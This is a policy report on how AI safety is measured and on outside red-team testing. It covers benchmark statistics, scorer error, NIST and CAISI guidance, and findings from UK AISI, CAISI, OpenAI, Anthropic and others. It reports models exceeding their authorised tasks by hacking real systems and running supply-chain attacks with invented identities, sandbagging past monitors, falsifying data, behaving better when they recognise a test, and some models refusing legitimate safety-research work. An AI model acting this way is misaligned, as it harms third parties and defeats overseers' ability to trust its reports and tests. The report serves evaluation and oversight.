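MLCommons (2025) added French to its safety test in version 1.1, which it released at the Paris summit that February. In June 2026 the MLCommons website still described the English safety test as version 1.0, alongside a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, version 0.5. The safety test consists of single questions from unsophisticated users, so a good grade is weak evidence of how well a chatbot would withstand a determined attacker over a long conversation.

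The jailbreak draft applies known attack techniques to 1,200 prompts. MLCommons reports that 35 of the 39 text models it tested received a lower grade under attack than without it, and that safety scores fell by about 20% on average. MLCommons didn't name the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites this drop as evidence that safety defences weaken under deliberate attack.

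Even this draft uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can adapt. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval let a program revise its prompts after each failure. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Attacks that worked on one model also often failed on another, which suggests that a common set of attacks could favour the models on which those particular attacks work least well.

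In February, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme that would turn official results into a risk label for buyers, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The developers of the tested models also help to design the test. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations in its working group. The group is open to anyone, and developers are more likely to accept a standard they helped to write. However, a regulator that adopted the label would need someone with no product in the test to check it.

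### Two models and a pass line

Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot to give unsafe answers to at most 1.5% of prompts, and tests two models on 1,200 prompts each. Model A passes with 12 unsafe answers (1.0%), and Model B fails with 20 (1.7%).

The prompts are only a sample of the dangerous questions people might ask, and another 1,200 would have produced somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. Wilson's method, which suits small percentages, gives 0.6% to 1.7% for A and 1.1% to 2.6% for B. Both ranges include 1.5%, so the test has not established that A meets the standard or that B misses it.

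It has not established that A is safer than B either. The standard error of a rate p from n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.29 percentage points for A and 0.37 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.29² + 0.37²), or about 0.47 points. The observed difference of 0.67 points is only 1.4 times its standard error, and statisticians usually look for about 2 times. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time.

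More prompts would help. If both models kept the same rates of unsafe answers, the intervals would shrink like this:

| Prompts per model | Interval for A | Interval for B | What the regulator could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.6% to 1.7% | 1.1% to 2.6% | Neither result is clear |
| 12,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 1.45% to 1.9% | A passes and is safer than B, but B might just pass |
| 24,000 | 0.9% to 1.1% | 1.51% to 1.8% | A passes and B fails |

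Model B needs so many prompts because its rate is close to the line. The extra prompts must also be different questions. If the regulator made 12,000 prompts by rewording each of the original 1,200 nine times, it would learn more about those 1,200 questions but little about any others. According to Executive Gov, a NIST report on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions it has not seen. A regulator mostly cares about the unseen questions. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking has only 25 scenarios, so its rate of 0.8% presumably comes from running them many times, which cannot show how a model would behave in other scenarios.

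The regulator could also learn more from the tests it has already run, if both models answered the same prompts. Suppose B failed on all 12 prompts that A failed on, plus another eight. A would then have done better on all eight prompts where their results differed, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were equally safe. If they failed on entirely different prompts, the evidence would be much weaker. The totals are 12 and 20 in both cases, so a regulator should ask for the results on each prompt.

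The regulator must also decide who has the burden of proof. At 1,200 prompts, both models would fail if the company had to show that a model's whole interval was below 1.5%, but both would pass if the regulator had to show that it was above 1.5%. Putting the burden on companies gives them a reason to pay for larger tests, but it could keep a safe model off the market until they do.

### What a different scorer would change

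The example so far assumes a scorer that makes no mistakes. If the regulator switched to one that misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the new scorer would catch about 11 of model A's 12 unsafe answers and add about 12 false alarms. It would flag about 23 answers in total, or 1.9%, and model A would fail although none of its answers had changed. Because safe answers are so common, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are unsafe answers.

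Real scorers can be much worse. The one in the draft jailbreak benchmark has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If those rates applied to every answer in the example, A would score about 30.2% and B about 30.6%, so the difference between them would almost disappear. MLCommons says these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

Ghosh and colleagues consider scorer error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate and acknowledge that it can put a model's grade in doubt. They argue that comparison with a reference system removes much of the problem, since the same scorer judges both. But false alarms push models' scores closer together. If model A were the reference, model B would have 1.67 times as many unsafe answers and get a "Fair". With the scorer that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the ratio would fall to about 1.3 and B would get a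 "Good".

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute and elsewhere, found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models.

### Leaks, tuning and saturation

Even a precise score can mislead if the model has trained on the questions. Secret prompts can leak through a developer's logs, so some evaluators withheld theirs from Claude Fable 5. MLCommons can replace prompts with others from its reserve and watch for models that do suspiciously well on the old ones.

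Keeping benchmark questions secret makes them awkward to use as legal evidence. A company facing a fine would want to see which questions it got wrong and whether they were fair, but showing it the questions would spoil them for later tests. A court or an independent expert could examine them in confidence, which would protect the test but leave the public with little way to judge it.

A developer can also tune a model to a test without seeing the secret part. AILuminate counts unsafe answers and gives no credit for useful ones, so a chatbot that refused every request would score "Excellent". A developer could exploit this less obviously by studying the 12 published hazards and making its model refuse anything that resembles them, including a nurse's question about overdoses. MLCommons discourages this and can permanently ban a company that breaks its rules. However, it relies partly on developers'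 own declarations to detect violations, so a regulator might want to inspect the training records. Models that recognise a test and behave better during it cause a related problem, even if nobody trained them to do so.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too well for it to separate them. The few remaining failures on a safety test may then be mostly scoring mistakes, and models with near-perfect scores on a test of dangerous knowledge can still differ greatly in practical skill. The usual remedy is a harder test, but a law that names the old one would need an amendment, and scores from the two tests would not be comparable. This supports the advice Ee and colleagues gave NIST in 2024.

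### When a safety score measures general ability

A model may score better on a safety benchmark only because it has become more capable overall. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, and checked how closely scores on a range of safety benchmarks correlated with it.

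"Safetywashing" found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on such a test as progress on safety, which is the practice the paper's title refers to. Resistance to jailbreaks followed capability much less. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

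The 2024 paper covers the models of that time, but a regulator can apply its method to any benchmark. AILuminate's published grades, for instance, do not seem to follow capability closely. Llama 3.1 405B got the same grade as a version about a fiftieth of its size, and the small Gemma 2 9B did better than GPT-4o. Gray Swan's results on reward hacking are harder to interpret because the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. A regulator would have to compare models of similar ability to see what their safety training had added.

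Low ability can also look like safety. When MLCommons tried out questions that combined text with images, some open models seemed safe because they misunderstood the question. Ghosh and colleagues call this "safe by accident". If such a model got better at reading images, it might become more dangerous without any change to its safeguards.

### From a score to a harm

Nobody has established how much harm follows from a given score. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, a possible source of harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. AILuminate measures hazards. Its overall grade gives every unsafe answer the same weight, so tax advice without a disclaimer counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas.

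If the 1,200 prompts were split evenly over 12 hazards, with 100 for each, Model A's 12 unsafe answers could be one per hazard or all 12 on weapons. Separate grades for each hazard would show which, but each would be based on only 100 prompts. One unsafe answer in 100 gives a confidence interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, which is too wide for most decisions. Improving one grade may also worsen another. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training a model to do better on one aspect of responsible AI, such as privacy or fairness, consistently made it worse on others.

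Tests of dangerous knowledge also do not measure harm directly. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly, and that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. These results are useful for comparing models, but they do not show whether a novice with the best model could make a chemical weapon, which would also require materials, equipment and practical skill.

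An uplift study tests more directly than a benchmark how much a model helps people. Researchers give some people the model and others only the usual sources, such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do. This takes far longer than running 600 questions, and for the worst weapons researchers can test only harmless substitutes. A regulator could use a benchmark to decide which models need an uplift study, so that a company with a misleading score would face some extra testing rather than lose its product.

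### Work on common methods

CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. Civil rights groups welcomed the draft in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), but wanted it expanded. On 24 November 2026, CAISI published a separate draft on how to study uplift driven by super intelligence (SI) and asked for comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduces that draft. Both drafts are voluntary, so a developer may ignore them.

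NIST has also begun to run tests itself. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a new programme grades models on data that only NIST has. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) explains that this reduces the risk that models have trained on the answers. The programme starts with scientific image analysis, which has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the same arrangement could be used for questions about hacking or biology.

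Another draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests for their own needs. A hospital would learn more from a test built around its own work than from a general score. But a regulator could not easily compare the hospital's results with a bank's, so the draft does little to help compare developers.

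Abroad, ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, cooperate in a network of government institutes that they set up in November 2024. They originally called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), appeared in July. It advises them to:

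- define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark;
- check for saturation and leaked questions;
- calculate whether there are enough questions to detect the difference they care about;
- compare automated scores with human judgements on a sample of answers.

The guide also says that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way. But to find the most each model can do, they may need to word the questions differently, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. A regulator that insisted on identical prompts could therefore underestimate what a dangerous model can do.

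The network's guide leaves out much of what a regulator would need. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of safeguards, uplift studies or a model's tendency to misbehave, and it mostly leaves aside agents that carry out long tasks. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so an evaluator who followed it could produce a sound result but would get no help in deciding whether that result was acceptable.

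Formal standards do not fill this gap yet. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, sets requirements for procedures and governance, but MLCommons points out that it does not specify measurements for showing that a model's risk is acceptable. A company could therefore meet the standard with a weak test, as long as it documented the test well. In the EU, a European standard could matter more than the Code, because under Article 55 a developer that complied with one would be legally presumed to have met the duties it covers.

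### Whether the law should wait for the tests

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that several duties in the federal law OpenAI proposed in June 2026 depend on methods that nobody has built. Khan (2026) makes the case in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which comments on the proposal line by line. OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release and certified outsiders to assess developers regularly. Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure a model's ability to escape human control or to speed up AI research, two of the main dangers the proposal covers. Khan finds no agreed evaluation methods even for hacking and weapons.

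Khan also worries about OpenAI's plan to have CAISI develop the measurements together with the companies it measures. Whoever defines a benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, so Khan warns that a neutral law resting on "industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Khan would let companies contribute their expertise but have CAISI publish the methods, get outsiders to validate them and keep the final say.

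This is more serious because OpenAI's proposal, like the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws, and Khan fears a similar gap between the loss of those laws and the point when federal rules work. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents must be reported.

Supporters of a legal mandate reply that testing methods will develop too slowly without one, because few firms will invest in a good test for loss of control if no developer has to buy it. OpenAI makes a cautious version of this argument in its proposal, which would give CAISI money and staff first, add duties gradually, and make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI could carry them out. The proposal would also fund new assessment organisations.

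American car emissions law provides a precedent. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in some exhaust gases by the middle of the decade, although carmakers protested that they lacked the technology. They missed the original deadline, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. However, engineers in 1970 could already measure exhaust gases, whereas no equivalent measurement exists for loss of control of AI.

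The history of AI testing gives only modest support to the argument that a legal duty would lead to better benchmarks. Biden's executive order called for benchmarks and guidance in October 2023. CAISI published its draft on running benchmarks 27 months later, a year after Trump had revoked the order, and the draft contains no pass marks. A legal duty would probably speed up work on problems that mainly need effort and money, such as writing new questions or making scorers more accurate. It is less likely to produce an agreed measure of something researchers do not yet understand well.

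Lawmakers could therefore require developers to report how many questions they used, how often their scorer is wrong and how wide the resulting interval is, since developers can already do this. A duty to stay below a particular score could wait until outsiders had validated the test. Congress could also address Khan's concern about timing by leaving state rules in force until the federal tests were ready.

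## What outside testing has found and what it can miss

The best-documented results of outside testing come from small teams that spent weeks or months attacking one company's safeguards and then explained to its engineers how they got through. Developers can seldom work out what to fix from a benchmark score.

### Flaws that developers fixed

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and other software for its user. Early access helped CAISI learn how the system worked before it attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker,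 but after more work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It had deep access to OpenAI's models and safeguards, and the two teams met about once a week. When OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, UK AISI attacked it again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product's settings, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters.

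UK AISI's main target was the universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. By the end of testing, finding one took sophisticated work and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 other outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts on ChatGPT Agent, that 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that OpenAI had fixes in place before the launch.

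Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, documents on the filters' design, and the score the filters gave to each attempt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of the weaknesses, but restructured the whole system to fix a design problem revealed by one universal jailbreak.

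These are the companies' own accounts, and they had reason to choose flattering examples. But UK AISI's wider results suggest that safeguards can improve under attack. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found one for every system they tested. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, systems differed widely, usually because some companies had put much more effort into defences than others.

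OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings. HuffPost's *ChatGPT*, a Greek summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes OpenAI's models as more willing than the researchers expected to help with dangerous requests, including some about weapons and illegal drugs. The public versions had extra filters, so the results did not directly show what customers could obtain. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released after the tests, resisted misuse much better. But METR had a version of GPT-5 by 10 July, so the exercise probably explains little of the improvement. A competitor has the skill to find flaws and little reason to hide them, though it also knows that its own models will be tested in return.

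Other findings never became public. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, at an event run by NIST and Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who say officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Company representatives attended the event, so the developers may have learned of the weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check whether the developers fixed them. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports, and Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among the officials who told it to stop.

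### Whether a result has ever stopped a release

As far as the public record shows, no outsider's test result has stopped or delayed the release of a frontier model. Developers did hold models back in 2026, but they gave other reasons:

| Model | What the developer did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work | The large increase in its capabilities |
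| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI began with about 20 companies | A request from the White House |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI did not release it | Internal tests and its own researchers' concerns |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic delayed it by six weeks | Time to improve safety and security |

The GPT-5.6 case involved outsiders, since OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, but neither side published a test result that explained the request. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6* quotes Sam Altman as calling extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" while objecting to the government choosing the customers. Anthropic would also be relying on its own judgement if it extended its November delay, which it could do if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier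 model to address security*).

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (Vanguard, 2026) attributes the decision to internal testing, while *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes it to worries raised by OpenAI's researchers. On 28 September, the day OpenAI announced the decision, UK AISI published evidence that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes went far outside its authorised task. OpenAI had known the main results for at least three and a half weeks. Those results may have made OpenAI more cautious about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company did not credit them.

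GPT-6 Astra itself went on sale on 3 September although UK AISI had already reported this behaviour. OpenAI disclosed the finding and relied on its safeguards to prevent such actions in public use. Some of the outside work was also hurried or incomplete at the launch:

- UK AISI was still running experiments to find out how far the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation had affected the results.
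- Apollo Research had three days, and for only two of them did it have fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read.
- SecureBio agreed to five business days and received four, according to NPR, so it tested less than it would have liked.

An outside finding helped take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market after their release, but only because the Commerce Department acted on it with its export-control letter. Testers may also have caused short, unannounced delays, since fixing a flaw before a launch takes time.

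### Trouble after a reassuring test

Outside testers rarely give a model a pass or a fail, but readers may take a reassuring result in one area as general approval. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research, and METR reached the same conclusion from its tests. The next month Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol caused an incident at UK AISI, whose *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" by the two models.

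UK AISI had told the models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It gave them access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that block hacking. UK AISI identified 19 actions outside the exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two (OpenAI, 2026), which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. The evaluation began on 25 July. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI thinks the activity may have happened partly because nobody had told the models exactly what they could do on the internet.

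METR's June result concerned the model's skill at AI research, not whether the model would stay within its instructions, so this incident did not prove the result wrong. But after this and other incidents, Anthropic raised its own assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a clearer warning. It found that the model tended to cheat, weeks before agents running on that model and others broke into Hugging Face. But testing a single model on set tasks could not show what hundreds of agents would do together once they reached the internet.

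When testing OpenAI's models, the firm Irregular told them they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. The fictional company they were supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, and one model broke into that site. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping such tests. Outside testing of dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, and the risk grows as models get better at hacking.

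### Abilities that a test does not bring out

UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network without the deliberate weaknesses that such exercises usually contain. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

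A test with tighter limits on time or spending would have given a different result. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If UK AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded a failure at least half the time, and might have told the public that the network was still fairly safe from that model. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. UK AISI had found in earlier work that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress.

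UK AISI therefore describes its results as a minimum estimate of what these models can do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could each improve the results. The results could also exaggerate the danger to a real company, because a configuration mistake let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines, and no human defenders were watching.

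A model might also sandbag, or fail on purpose. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to do badly on a test, could do so without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging. Although the experiment does not show that the model would underperform without being told to, it gives testers less reason to be reassured when they find no sign of sandbagging in a model's reasoning.

### Different testers, different verdicts

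The results of outside testing depend heavily on the testers' skill and persistence. CAISI's team first thought the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent could not be exploited, but a few more days of work produced a working attack. If the team had stopped earlier, readers of its report could not have known that more testing would change the conclusion.

Scope matters just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests for the same fault in the model that gave opposite impressions. OpenAI's own test set extremely hard hacking problems and placed a tempting target nearby that was outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

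UK AISI also gave GPT-6 Astra a hard hacking problem in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers. When UK AISI stated more clearly that the internet was out of bounds, the model carried out such attacks in 2 of 500 runs.

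UK AISI later reported a higher rate, perhaps because it had continued its experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports completed attacks in 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on this test, though it did far better on OpenAI's.

OpenAI acknowledged that its test used only two planted targets and gave limited evidence about other situations. In Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, called the sudden drop to almost zero a sign of "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses particular symptoms without changing their cause. OpenAI replies that it did not train the model on this kind of trap, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. UK AISI's result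 is what one would expect if OpenAI had fixed only part of the problem, but it doesn't prove Greenblatt right.

Some tests that find no misbehaviour are also less informative than they look. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused the work. A model can't sabotage a task it declines, so those refusals reveal little about how it would behave if it accepted.

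### From the test to ordinary use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said this gets harder as testers move from a single model to a product and then to groups of agents, because more can vary at each step.

In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Because such people often test the models, a professional tester might see slightly better behaviour than a customer does.

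To test its models in conditions closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were each given every conversation up to the last turn and produced that turn themselves, while another AI simulated the results of their actions. GPT-6 Astra was flagged 34 times (0.063% of tasks) for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged 73 times (0.135%).

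OpenAI learns more about how its model behaves inside the company by testing it with the company's own records than with an invented scenario. It learns less about how the model behaves for customers, who use it for other things, and OpenAI warns against treating the results as a direct measure of safety outside the company. An outside tester could use the same method only if a developer shared its records.

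### Models that recognise a test

Because models may behave better when they notice a test, testers search their written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. The GPT-6 Astra system card contains figures from two kinds of test:

| Test | Model | Runs in which the reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six artificial settings that tempt a model to deceive or sabotage | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
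| Same settings | GPT-6 Astra, "xhigh" effort | 41.1% |
| Same settings | GPT-5.5, "xhigh" effort | 27.7% |
| OpenAI: replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Same tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original coding sessions | Several models | 0.76% |

The newer model mentioned a test more often in both designs. But it did this far less often in the replays, which suggests that realistic material helps. In another check, OpenAI showed an AI judge each replay beside the original session and asked which was real. The judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

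Anthropic's models show a smaller change. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports about 30% more such remarks from Claude Mythos Preview than from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thinks most of the increase came from Mythos Preview refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, so a rise in remarks does not always mean a model has become more suspicious.

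The cases in which GPT-6 Astra said it recognised a test cannot explain all of its good results. When OpenAI left out every replay in which either model mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all replays. Apollo's results support the same conclusion. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Even if GPT-6 Astra had noticed the test in half its runs and behaved honestly in all of those, its rate in the other half would be only 0.34%, compared with 36% for the older model.

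Testers have difficulty detecting when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. Transluce found that older models sometimes wrote down that they had recognised who was asking, whereas newer ones changed their behaviour without mentioning it. OpenAI measured how well its models could obey instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as to think about something unrelated. For reasoning of similar length, GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the high rates of recognition and the short testing period. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds no convincing evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and does not rule out that GPT-6 Astra is only pretending to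 be aligned.

Suspecting that its surroundings are simulated can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether UK AISI's internet was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The finding would be much less worrying if the model attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, and was reliably right about that. But models can mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. UK AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had described real surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds, and the model in Irregular's test took a real website for part of the exercise.

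### The charge of security theatre

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether AI red-teaming was "security theatre", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined the research literature and recent exercises by AI companies and others. The exercises differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in the version of the system that testers attacked, the testers' skills and resources, and what anyone did with the results.

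Feffer and colleagues argued that red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk of AI comes close to theatre. To make exercises more meaningful, they offered a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after each one.

The 2025 work with CAISI and UK AISI is good evidence against the stronger charge that red-teaming achieves nothing. The testers had a specific target and deep access, and the developers fixed what the testers found. The criticism applies better to a system card that mentions "external experts" without explaining what they tried. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an association of evaluators, told NPR that transparency about such details was "quite poor overall".

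### Three replies to the charge

One reply is to use tests only as evidence of danger. A working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but a hundred failed attempts may mean only that the testers were unlucky or short of time. The evidence for this asymmetry is strong. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to defeat Zero Energy, but two newer models did so within months, and the flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until CAISI tried harder to exploit them. Even evidence of danger needs careful interpretation, because a simulation can exaggerate the danger. The rule also doesn't help a company decide whether to release a model, because no number of tests would count in favour of release.

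Another reply is to combine tests with records of real incidents and with monitoring after release. UK AISI has shown that using incident records works. It built its supply-chain test from cases in which models had attacked real software projects, and the test exposed the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before customers had the model. UK AISI believes it could expand this method considerably. But the method tests for failures that have happened before, and UK AISI calls detecting entirely new ones an "urgent and open technical question".

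The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Monitoring ended the July incident at UK AISI within about an hour of the first alert, but the models had by then been active for up to three days. OpenAI missed its agents' break-ins for two months. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to all public use in which the model operates tools. In trials where OpenAI told the model to secretly sabotage its systems, a sensitive monitor with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions missed almost nothing. OpenAI's working system, which has to decide which alerts justify paging a person, was easier to evade. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

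Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed, which would help with models that recognise tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, which is a reason to combine sampling with tests that look for problems in advance.

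The third reply is to require a safety case, which UK AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Suppose Tarn claims that a novice cannot get real help with a biological weapon from Tarn 4. It might argue that its filter stops almost all direct requests, that an expert needs days to find a way round it, and that Tarn would notice and ban the attacker before then. Tarn has to support each step with evidence and state its assumptions, for instance that a banned attacker cannot open another account. An outsider can then look for the weakest step. UK AISI used much the same reasoning when it judged OpenAI's biological safeguards, relying on both the difficulty of an attack and the likelihood of a ban.

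Safety cases have the least evidence behind them so far. UK AISI has published a template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a worked example for safeguards against misuse. Neither shows whether companies that write safety cases release safer models. Developers are also becoming less able to use the simplest argument, that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", so a safety case for it has to depend on the safeguards and on the model's good behaviour. Evidence of good behaviour is doubtful when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

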